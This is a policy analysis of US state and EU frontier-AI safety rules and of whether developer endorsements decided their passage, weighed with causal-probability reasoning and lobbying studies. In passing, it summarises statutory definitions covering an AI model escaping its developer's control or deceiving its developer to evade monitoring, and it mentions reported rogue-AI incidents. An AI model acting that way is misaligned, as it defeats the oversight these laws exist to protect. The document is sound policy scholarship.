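# Did outside advocates' AI policy wins depend on endorsement by frontier developers?

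## The laws, the EU code and who fought over them

Since 2025 California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the companies that build the most powerful AI models, and the European Union has issued a code of practice for the same companies. The state laws deal with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or running a large cyberattack unsupervised. Advocacy groups that build no models campaigned for these rules. Some of the companies covered also supported the rules, which makes it hard to tell who was responsible for which results.

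California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), is the clearest case. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, which in California means they worked on the proposal with the legislator who wrote it and campaigned for its passage. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025. The final votes came on 12 and 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

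Both sides then took some credit. In KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said he was proud to have helped "bring industry to the table". Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode, was proud of having worked on the law with Newsom and with Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it. *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), a press release from another sponsor, Economic Security California Action, presents the signing as the end of a multi-year campaign and does not mention Anthropic.

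These accounts don't contradict each other, since a campaign that has run for years can still need a company's endorsement in the last week, or can be nearly won by then. The question is whether the advocates would have won if Anthropic had kept quiet, and the same question applies to the other rules and companies. If so, groups that don't build models have real leverage of their own; if not, they can win roughly what some developer is prepared to accept.

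### Who took part

The outside advocates at the centre of the California fight were Encode, a youth-led nonprofit; the Secure AI Project; and Economic Security California Action, which also wanted the state to build a public computing cluster. They are funded by donations and sell no AI. They were part of a much larger coalition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the bill's last committee hearing, lists more than fifty registered supporters, including the state labour federation, the children's media group Common Sense Media, the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks) and the University of California. Anthropic is the only frontier developer on the list.

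A "frontier developer" here is a company that trains the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta or Elon Musk's xAI, and an endorsement is its public statement of support for a named bill. Many positions fall short of that. OpenAI did not endorse SB 53, Fortune (2025) reported, and Meta called it a "positive step" only after Newsom had signed it. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, described both companies as giving soft support while warning against a patchwork of state rules. OpenAI had opposed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, so perhaps the lack of loud opposition from other developers mattered more in 2025 than Anthropic's endorsement.

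Companies can also oppose a bill through their trade groups. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association opposed SB 53 outright. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association were listed as "oppose unless amended". In a joint letter, those three argued that a revenue threshold would exempt small companies with dangerous models, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They also called a million-dollar fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They acknowledged that recent amendments had improved the bill. The committee's staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after those amendments, so the list of opponents may overstate the opposition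 that remained by the final votes.

Opposition also came from investors. The best known is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which a news digest from AllMind names among the critics of SB 53 and those who prefer federal rules to state ones.

Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act). Governors Newsom, Kathy Hochul of New York and J.B. Pritzker of Illinois had to decide whether to sign their states' bills. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group under Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener based SB 53 on those recommendations, and Anthropic cited the working group in its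 endorsement. Newsom had therefore already asked for something like SB 53, which may have helped it succeed, as may the advocates and Anthropic.

### What SB 53 requires

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). The count includes fine-tuning and other later training. Developers above that threshold are "large frontier developers", with heavier duties, if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up funded by investors, with little revenue, would have only the lighter duties even if it trained an enormous model.

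The main duty on large developers is to publish and comply with a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". It must explain how the company decides that a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what the company does about that risk, and whether it brings in outsiders to check. It must also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally, and the security of the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy the model. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with its reasons.

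The statute defines a catastrophic risk quite narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model would also have to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision; or escape the control of its developer or user.

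SB 53 doesn't specify how safe a model has to be. A developer can set itself a lenient threshold, publish it and comply with the law by sticking to it. The working group's slogan for this approach was "trust but verify". Anthropic said in its endorsement that the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers already did, and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. That made the bill easy to endorse. The bill still mattered, because a company could previously drop a voluntary promise quietly without breaking any law. Anthropic argued that without a legal duty, competition could push developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure.

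Besides the framework, the law requires transparency reports. Every frontier developer must publish one when it releases a new or substantially modified model, with basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

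Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Surprisingly, theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. But a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

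The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess or manage such incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the act, to the authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Only the state's attorney general can sue over breaches of the publication and reporting duties. The penalty applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation.

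### How the five measures compare

SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have gone well beyond disclosure. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, developers would have had to hire outside auditors and, before training a model, put safety protocols in place, including a way to shut the whole system down. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for repeat offences.

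New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act while SB 53 was still moving through California's. The act as passed gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, New York later aligned the act with California's law. Illinois then copied much of both laws and added a yearly audit, in which an outside body checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Advocates had wanted audits in the earlier laws but failed to get them. According to law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the audits and the duty to have a framework both start in 2028.

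Independent experts drafted the EU code, which, unlike the laws, is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents it as a convenient way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign the code. The safety and security chapter applies only to makers of the most advanced models. The other chapters cover transparency and copyright.

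| Measure | Dates and outcome | Main demands on developers | Position of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Passed August 2024; vetoed September 2024 | Safety protocols before training, ability to shut models down, outside audits | Anthropic gave cautious support; OpenAI opposed it |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI did not; Meta praised it after the signing |
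| RAISE Act (New York) | Passed June 2025; signed December 2025, then aligned with SB 53; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | OpenAI backed the approach shared by the three state laws in 2026 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Much the same as SB 53, plus yearly third-party audits and incident reports within 72 hours | OpenAI endorsed it |
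| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (EU) | Published 10 July 2025; voluntary | Commitments on safety and security, transparency and copyright | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed; xAI signed only the safety chapter; Meta is not a signatory |

SB 1047, the only measure that failed, had the weakest developer support, but it was also the most demanding of the state bills. A milder bill attracts companies and reassures governors, so support and passage would go together even if no governor cared what Anthropic or OpenAI thought. The last column therefore does not establish that developer support decides the outcome.

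California has since moved back towards the stricter ideas. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them. Later that month, amid alarm over incidents with rogue AI systems, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

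### Where a bill can die

An endorsement can help a bill only at stages the bill has yet to pass. A new bill first goes to the committees that handle its subject, which can reject it, leave it without a vote or demand changes. In California, a bill that would cost the state money usually also goes onto the "suspense file" of an appropriations committee, which later decides on many bills in one sitting, with little public explanation. SB 53 went through the suspense file in both chambers.

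The bill then goes to the floor, where the full chamber votes. If the second chamber has changed the text, the first must vote again to accept the changes.

When Anthropic announced its endorsement, SB 53 had already passed the Senate once and cleared both suspense files, and it had last been amended three days earlier. The public endorsement could therefore influence only one more committee hearing, the final floor votes and the governor's decision. Private conversations could have had an effect earlier. Clark's remark about working with Wiener implies that Anthropic was involved before it said so publicly, and a bill's author may well soften the text to win over a company that has not yet taken a public position.

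A governor can veto a bill that the legislature has passed, as Newsom did with SB 1047. He wrote that the bill imposed strict standards on large models without considering whether they were being used in high-risk settings. *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, published by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, instead blamed pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbying. In New York, the governor can also negotiate changes to a bill in exchange for signing it, and the legislature then passes those changes as a chapter amendment. The changes can remove much of what the bill's supporters wanted.

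Even after a state law is signed, a federal law on the same subject can preempt, or override, it. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Congress considered preemption in 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz tried to attach a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI rules to a federal budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium.

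## How to test whether a win depended on an endorsement

An endorsement can help a bill pass the legislature, help persuade the governor to sign it, change its text, or change how companies behave once the law is in force. The same endorsement can do some of these things and not others. Anthropic's public endorsement of SB 53, for example, came too late to change the text, but it may have helped the bill pass its final votes or helped persuade Newsom to sign it.

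A win depended on an endorsement if, without the endorsement, the win would not have happened or would have been materially different. Deciding which differences are material takes some judgement. Losing the audits from the Illinois law would surely count, while moving a reporting deadline by a few days probably wouldn't.

An endorsement was *necessary* for a win if the bill would have failed without it, and *redundant* if the bill would have succeeded anyway. An endorsement is *sufficient* if adding it to a bill that would otherwise fail makes the bill succeed.

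When several companies support a bill, it helps to ask what would have happened without any developer's support, as well as without each company's. Suppose a governor will sign a bill only if at least one developer endorses it, and two do. Neither endorsement was necessary, because the other would have been enough, but the bill would have failed if both companies had stayed silent.

### The chance that an endorsement was necessary

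Nobody can rerun a legislative session with one press release removed, so the best available answer is a probability. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the chance that an event would not have happened without some cause, given that both the cause and the event did happen. Call the chance of a win with the endorsement p1 and the chance without it p0. If the endorsement never hurts, and the company's decision to endorse doesn't depend on the bill's prospects, the probability that the endorsement was necessary is

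(p1 − p0) / p1

In an invented set of 100 similar bills, 85 would pass with an endorsement and 70 would pass without one, so p1 is 0.85 and p0 is 0.70. Since the endorsement never causes a bill to fail, the 70 bills that would pass without it are among the 85 that pass with it. The other 15 of the 85 wins, or about 0.18, needed the endorsement. If only 20 of the bills would pass without an endorsement, then 65 of the 85 wins, or about 0.76, needed it.

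An endorsed bill passes 85% of the time in both cases, so seeing one pass doesn't help tell the cases apart. Nearly all the difficulty is in estimating p0, which nobody observes.

Tian and Pearl mention that courts have often held someone responsible for a harm only if their conduct more than doubled the risk of it, which corresponds to a probability of necessity above one half. The same threshold works for endorsements. If a bill already had a better than even chance of passing, no endorsement could have doubled that chance, and the win probably didn't depend on the endorsement.

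The endorsement could still have been worth having. In the first invented case, 30 bills would fail without an endorsement, and half of those would pass with one. An advocate who doesn't know which bills those are should want the endorsement for all of them, even though most of the wins would have come anyway. So the fact that advocates sought a company's endorsement isn't evidence that they couldn't have won without it.

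Both assumptions can fail. An endorsement might hurt if legislators suspect the company of trying to burden smaller rivals, or if it drives other supporters out of the coalition. If it can hurt, the formula gives only a minimum. Tian and Pearl's bounds put the probability that the win depended on the endorsement between 0.18 and 0.35 in the first invented case, and between 0.76 and 0.94 in the second.

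The problem is more serious if companies endorse bills that are already doing well. Suppose (again inventing the numbers) that 85% of endorsed bills pass and 40% of unendorsed bills do. The formula then gives 0.53, which suggests that about half the wins needed the endorsement. But if companies chose popular bills, 70% of which would have passed anyway, the true figure is again 0.18, and a simple comparison of endorsed and unendorsed bills overstates it threefold.

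A bill's text can change by degrees, so it needs a slightly different treatment. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the idea to outcomes with several ordered levels. For an AI bill, these might be no law, a law requiring disclosure, and a law requiring disclosure and audits. One can then ask how likely it is that the outcome would have been different without the endorsement, and how likely each alternative would have been. If advocates gave up audits to get an endorsement, the alternative might have been no law or a stronger one. The assumption that endorsements never hurt is particularly doubtful here, since the same deal can raise the chance of some law passing and lower the chance of a strict one.

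### Three traps

A company can influence a bill before endorsing it, perhaps without any contact, because legislators may write a bill that they expect companies to tolerate. The later endorsement then looks redundant, since the bill was going to pass anyway. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) gives the example of European farm policy, where officials probably anticipate the farm lobby's reaction before proposing any reform. Evidence of this kind of influence could appear in early drafts, messages between the bill's author and staff, and provisions that were dropped before any company had taken a position. Comparing two bills by the same author also helps. Wiener's SB 1047 and SB 53 are close to a suitable pair, but Newsom vetoed the first before Wiener introduced the second, so Wiener may have been anticipating Newsom's reaction more than Anthropic's.

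Another mistake is to credit an endorsement for a bill's passage when the company already expected the bill to pass. Backing a likely winner carries little risk and may earn goodwill with the regulator. Vote counts from before the endorsement, the company's internal forecasts, and its record with other bills can help identify these cases. A company that has only endorsed winners may just be good at predicting. An early endorsement of a bill with poor odds, made against the wishes of the company's trade group, is much better evidence of influence than one made a few days before the final vote.

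Finally, advocacy can itself produce the endorsement. Advocates might persuade a company's leaders, win over its employees, or make some kind of law look inevitable. The endorsement may then be necessary for the win, but the advocates still had leverage, which they used to get the endorsement. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and later endorsed the Illinois bill, so something changed its position. To find out whether advocates did, a researcher would want to know what the company said before and after the campaign, who met whom, and which amendments the bill's author accepted in exchange for support. The researcher would also have to rule out commercial reasons, such as wanting the same rules in every state.

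This kind of evidence has its own biases. Researchers who trace the steps from lobbying to outcome tend to underestimate influence, according to Dür, because they miss what happens in private. Asking the participants is easier, but they often have reasons to distort their answers. In European trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complained that they were weak and the other side was powerful. Comparing the outcome with what each group wanted tends to overestimate influence, because a group can get what it wants through luck or someone else's work.

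Dür advises combining methods, and SB 53 is a good example of why. Its text is close to what Anthropic said it was already doing. Comparing what Anthropic wanted with the outcome would therefore suggest that Anthropic had a lot of influence, even if it had never contacted anyone in Sacramento.

### What research on lobbying suggests

No dataset of endorsements by AI companies is large enough to estimate p0. The closest substitute is research on lobbying in general, which gives some idea of how often campaigns succeed and what helps them.

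*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) is the most extensive study. Famous lobbying victories are a biased sample, so the researchers drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection. They then asked a lobbyist from each to name the issue he or she had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, ranging from huge to very obscure. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years.

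On six issues in ten, policy hadn't changed by the end. When it did change, large changes were more than twice as common as modest ones. A new rule therefore usually starts with poor odds, so an endorsement could well be necessary for it to pass. But a bill that has already passed one chamber and several committees has much better odds, and it would be wrong to give it the same p0 as a newly introduced bill.

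Money mattered less than one might expect. The better-resourced side won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on how resources were measured. This is partly because groups spend more when they see a chance of winning or when their opponents mobilise, and partly because rich and poor groups often lobby together. Every member of a coalition gets the same outcome, so we can't tell from the outcome alone which member mattered. The same problem arises with SB 53, which Encode and Anthropic both supported.

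Some of the coalitions in the study look similar to the ones behind the AI laws. Drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually fought each other over prices, together won more federal money for AIDS drugs. Unlikely allies weren't enough for the telephone companies, which recruited dozens of citizens' groups to help abolish a tax on phone bills but failed in Congress, mainly because the economy had worsened and legislators didn't want to lose the revenue. Car makers joined environmentalists in supporting limits on sulphur in petrol, over the objections of oil refiners. Baumgartner and colleagues thought new scientific evidence had made some action all but inevitable, so the car makers' support may well have been unnecessary.

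The White House's position had a much larger effect. For groups seeking change, the estimated chance of getting at least some of it within two years was 24% if the administration wasn't defending the existing policy, and 6% if it was. Moving from a large disadvantage in resources to a large advantage raised the chance from 17% to 32%. If these estimates were purely causal, the formula would give 0.75 for the absence of White House opposition and 0.47 for the advantage in resources. Both figures are too high, because presidents and lobbyists also choose which issues to fight over. Still, anyone studying a state AI law should probably find out what the governor wanted before asking what the companies wanted.

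The study is of limited use here because it is about Congress a quarter of a century ago and did not measure endorsements or state politics. But it does suggest that citizens' groups can compete with business. In sixteen conflicts between business and citizens' groups allied with unions or professional associations, business won nine and the coalitions won seven.

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) offers an explanation of how groups with little money could do so well. It argues that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, rather than buying votes or changing minds. Legislators care about many issues but have limited time and staff, so working on one issue leaves less for the others. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft amendments and news of who is wavering makes progress on an issue take less work. The legislator then puts more effort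 into that issue, much as a matching grant encourages a city to spend more on whatever the grant covers.

This explains why lobbyists spend most of their time with their allies, and why legislators welcome public interest groups that can offer neither donations nor large numbers of voters. A group like Encode doesn't need a frontier model to help draft a bill or keep its author informed. Much of its influence would come early, in the text and in how hard the author works for the bill, so a study that looked only for changed votes would miss it.

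The theory fits endorsements less well. A company's technical advice to a bill's author can be a subsidy of this kind, but a public endorsement in the last week does little of the author's work. If it helps, it presumably does so by reassuring undecided legislators or the governor. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbying sometimes works by changing preferences, but they think the conditions for this are fairly uncommon.

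Public attention may matter too. Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* compares the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. The stakes were high, but voters rarely paid attention, and organised managers largely made the rules. They relied mainly on lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, rather than donations. The book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), concludes that, in general, the more the public cares about an issue, the less disproportionate the influence of business becomes.

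If this carries over to AI, a developer's support should matter more in a technical argument about definitions than in a widely reported decision to sign or veto a bill. It should also matter less as the public grows more worried about AI, so an endorsement that mattered in 2025 might not matter as much in 2027.

In a later article, *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) adds that individual companies have been overtaking business associations as political actors, and that governments can play companies off against each other. In Britain after the financial crisis, large banks facing harsh reforms stopped defending their common interests and fought for their own. A developer's endorsement of an AI bill may therefore help by dividing the opposition. When a leading company says it can comply with a rule, legislators can no longer believe that the rule is unworkable for the whole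 industry.

### A finished case: the 2009 tobacco law

In June 2009 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to regulate tobacco products. Philip Morris, the market leader, backed the law, and its rivals opposed it. The case is useful because enough time has passed to see the law's effects, and because lawsuits have made public millions of pages of the industry's internal documents, a record with no equivalent for AI developers.

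The FDA had already tried to regulate cigarettes in the 1990s under President Clinton. As *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered* recounts, the industry won a Supreme Court ruling that the agency lacked the authority, so health groups needed Congress to grant it. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) describes the law as a compromise between those groups and Philip Morris that grew out of a failed 1997 deal to settle lawsuits against the industry. The groups and their allies in Congress believed they could win only by compromising.

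Philip Morris's support doesn't seem to have been enough to pass the 2009 tobacco law. *Permissive nicotine regulation as a complement to traditional tobacco control* records that a bill with the same name was defeated in 2004, and Glantz and colleagues say that the basic terms of the 2009 law were several years old. The more obvious change between 2004 and 2009 was the 2008 election. Still, the bill may have needed both the election and the company's support.

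Glantz and colleagues think that health groups could have got more in 2009 by fighting. They cite the laws that made airline flights smoke-free, which Congress passed despite vehement industry opposition, and a ruling that tobacco companies had broken racketeering law, which an appeals court upheld three weeks before the final vote. This seems somewhat optimistic, because banning smoking on planes is a much narrower measure than putting a whole industry under a regulator, and a united industry would have been a tougher opponent than a divided one. Passage might have depended on Philip Morris's endorsement, but the evidence doesn't show whether it did. The new president would very likely have signed the bill without that endorsement, since by Glantz and colleagues' account he was pro-health.

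The evidence of dependence on Philip Morris's endorsement is strongest for the law's text. The law bars the FDA from banning cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero. It exempts menthol from a ban on flavourings, lets products already on the market in February 2007 skip premarket approval, and gives the industry three non-voting seats on the scientific advisory committee. It also stops states from setting their own product standards. These provisions may not all have been included to win Philip Morris's support, since legislators from tobacco-growing states had their own reasons to want some of them. The company also didn't get everything it wanted, as its chairman complained about limits on advertising in the letter endorsing the bill.

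Concessions like these can last a long time. In 1965 Congress required warning labels on cigarette packets, and in return the industry got federal preemption of state and local controls on cigarette advertising. Health groups didn't get that preemption repealed until the 2009 law.

The internal documents also help explain why Philip Morris supported FDA regulation in 2009. The company started an eleven-year plan to restore its reputation in 1996, and a company paper from 1998 set out what "reasonable" FDA regulation would look like. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* shows that by 1999 tobacco companies were preparing internally for regulation while resisting it in public. Philip Morris had expected some kind of regulation for a decade and wanted a version it could accept, preferably one that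 protected its market lead. Its support in 2009 was therefore not simply a reaction to regulation that already looked likely to pass.

But it expected regulation partly because of the lawsuits, the FDA's first attempt and years of campaigning against the industry. To that extent, health advocates helped to produce the endorsement, and then made concessions in the text in exchange for it.

The law, which Congress passed with the backing of the largest tobacco company, required large graphic warnings on cigarette packets, but more than thirteen years later packets still didn't carry them. According to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*, the FDA proposed a set of warnings in 2011, cigarette companies challenged them as a violation of free speech, and an appeals court struck them down in 2012. The agency issued new warnings in 2020, but the companies kept litigating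 and won another postponement in December 2022.

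## California: from the veto of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53

SB 1047 began with people who worked in the AI industry. In the podcast interview *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), Wiener said start-up founders and employees of AI companies had invited him to a series of dinners in San Francisco. They worried that the public was relying on promises companies could break. In 2023 he published an outline of a bill and texted the link to investors and technology executives, but hardly anyone replied. He introduced the full bill in February 2024, and it attracted little attention for about three months. Then some popular accounts on X attacked it, and the fight became much bigger than he had expected.

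The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Besides the safety protocols, shutdown capability and audits, it would have created a Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance and update the list of covered models. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model. The most controversial provision would have let the state's attorney general sue for damages if a developer skipped the required precautions and its model then did serious harm.

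### Who opposed SB 1047, and who didn't

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 mainly because it was a state bill. In *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter sent to Wiener on 21 August and copied to Newsom, the company argued that biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, which federal agencies were better equipped to handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It also warned that engineers and companies might leave California.

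According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), the other opponents included Google, Mozilla and eight Democratic members of Congress from California. The Democrats, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were still in their infancy. Their opposition may have mattered more to Newsom than OpenAI's, since they belonged to his party. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill.

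Anthropic's position changed during the summer. In July it asked for amendments, and Wiener accepted many changes before the final votes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", The Verge reported. The letter also listed the bill's drawbacks and did not formally endorse it. A year later Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had had "mixed feelings" because precise testing requirements could quickly go out of date. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, was more direct, posting in late August that California should probably pass the bill.

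California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill than SB 53, at the end of August 2024, even though OpenAI and Google opposed it and Anthropic was only mildly in favour.

### What the veto shows

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced much of his veto message in its September 2025 analysis of SB 53. He objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in risky settings and that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing, but he agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

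Many people doubted that these were Newsom's real reasons. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, from early September 2025, says that he buckled under industry pressure. Some evidence supports this. The opposition was loud and well funded, Google thanked Newsom afterwards, and technology trade groups had already been making his point about small models.

But Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument in the message. He wrote that he disagreed with the view that California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress didn't act. If he had simply wanted to please OpenAI, he could have used OpenAI's argument to justify the veto, which would also have ruled out a second attempt.

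Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 also makes his stated reasons for the veto look incomplete. Like SB 1047, SB 53 covers only very large models, and it reserves its heavier duties for the biggest companies. He signed it even though the trade groups repeated their complaint about small developers and quoted a warning against thresholds based on company size from the report he had commissioned. Perhaps scope worried him less once the law required only disclosure, since covering the wrong companies would do less harm. But if scope was his main objection in 2024, SB 53 didn't resolve it.

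The veto is weak evidence that developers can stop a governor from signing a bill, because he may have given in to pressure or may have disliked liability and prescriptive testing for his own reasons. It does show that qualified support from Anthropic and a public post from Musk weren't enough to get a strict bill signed.

Public support wasn't enough to prevent the veto of SB 1047. Wiener said that polls, including one run jointly by supporters and opponents, put support for the bill near 80%. Kevin Frazier, one of the podcast's hosts, doubted that such polls mean much, because few people have thought about the subject.

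### How SB 53 grew

After the veto, Wiener started again with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047: whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the early 2025 version as largely a whistleblower bill. Wiener planned to add more once Newsom's working group had reported.

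The Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0 on 28 May, before the bill included any provisions on safety frameworks or incident reports. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's 12–0 vote on 1 July was on the same modest bill. We therefore can't infer much from either vote about whether legislators would have supported the law that Newsom eventually signed.

The working group published its final report on 17 June. According to Wiener, two of the group's three leaders had opposed SB 1047 and the third was more sympathetic. Transformer noted that the group's recommendations were still close to much of what Newsom had vetoed, except that the report did not seriously discuss liability. The group favoured transparency, incident reporting, independent evaluation, and protection for whistleblowers who report dangerous behaviour that isn't illegal. One of its arguments for transparency was that tobacco companies had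 hidden what they knew about cancer, and that AI companies likewise know far more about their products than the public does.

The report did not endorse any bill, but Wiener quickly used it to expand SB 53. On 8 July he added the transparency and reporting duties, and the next day he announced the change in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure Based on Recommendations*. The press release argued that the bill followed the advice of the governor's own experts and that it turned promises Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made into law. Both arguments came up repeatedly over the next three months.

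Encode AI (2025), the sponsor the committee lists as Encode Justice, made the same case on the same day. It also argued that California had to act because Congress hadn't. The US Senate had just voted down the federal moratorium on state AI laws, and Encode had organised five open letters during that fight.

The first vote on the expanded bill came on 16 July, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved it 10–0. The committee's staff analysis for that hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes support from a broad coalition of technology advocacy groups and names no frontier developer as a supporter. The committee strengthened the bill at this stage, adding yearly outside audits from 2030 and a duty to alert the police or another authority within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat.

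The table uses LegiScan's record of the votes.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Vote | State of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Senate floor | 37–0 | Whistleblower protection and CalCompute |
| 1 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 12–0 | Unchanged |
| 16 July | Assembly privacy committee | 10–0 | Transparency and incident reporting added; committee adds audits |
| 29 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–1 | Narrowed, with audits removed |
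| 5 September | Last amendments | – | Final text |
| 8 September | Anthropic endorses the bill | – | Final text |
| 11 September | Assembly privacy committee, second hearing | 12–1 | Final text |
| 12 September | Assembly floor | 59–7 | Final text |
| 13 September | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 29–8 | Final text |
| 29 September | Newsom signs | – | Law |

Two days before the Appropriations vote, Wiener was negotiating with technology companies and groups that opposed the bill, and trying to persuade Newsom, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). The amendments that followed cut the audits, lowered the maximum fine and raised the revenue threshold, among other concessions. No large AI company had publicly endorsed the bill when these amendments were made.

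### Why Anthropic endorsed it

Anthropic would have preferred a federal law, but said that powerful AI would advance even without a consensus in Washington. It liked that SB 53 relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill, and that it treated small companies more lightly. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic didn't want to stifle competition, or even be accused of it.

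Anthropic also stood to benefit commercially from the bill. It already did most of what the bill required, so the law would add little burden for Anthropic while holding its rivals to a similar standard. Amodei said that Anthropic had done its safety testing while growing fast, and that other large companies could do the same. This doesn't make the endorsement insincere, but Anthropic had good reasons to want the bill whether or not advocates had asked for its support.

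Anthropic also said the bill was too weak in places. It said that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, that companies should have to give more detail about their tests, and that regulators should be able to update the rules. A company seeking the weakest possible law would probably not have asked for these changes, but Anthropic asked for them after the text was final, when doing so carried little risk.

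Wiener was delighted. He told KQED that it could be hard to tell where AI companies would come down on safety, but "Never Anthropic". He was more measured in an interview later that month, Zeff (2025), *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. He said Anthropic had been "really constructive", but probably didn't love every part of the bill and had decided it was worth supporting on balance.

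### Would the legislature have passed it anyway?

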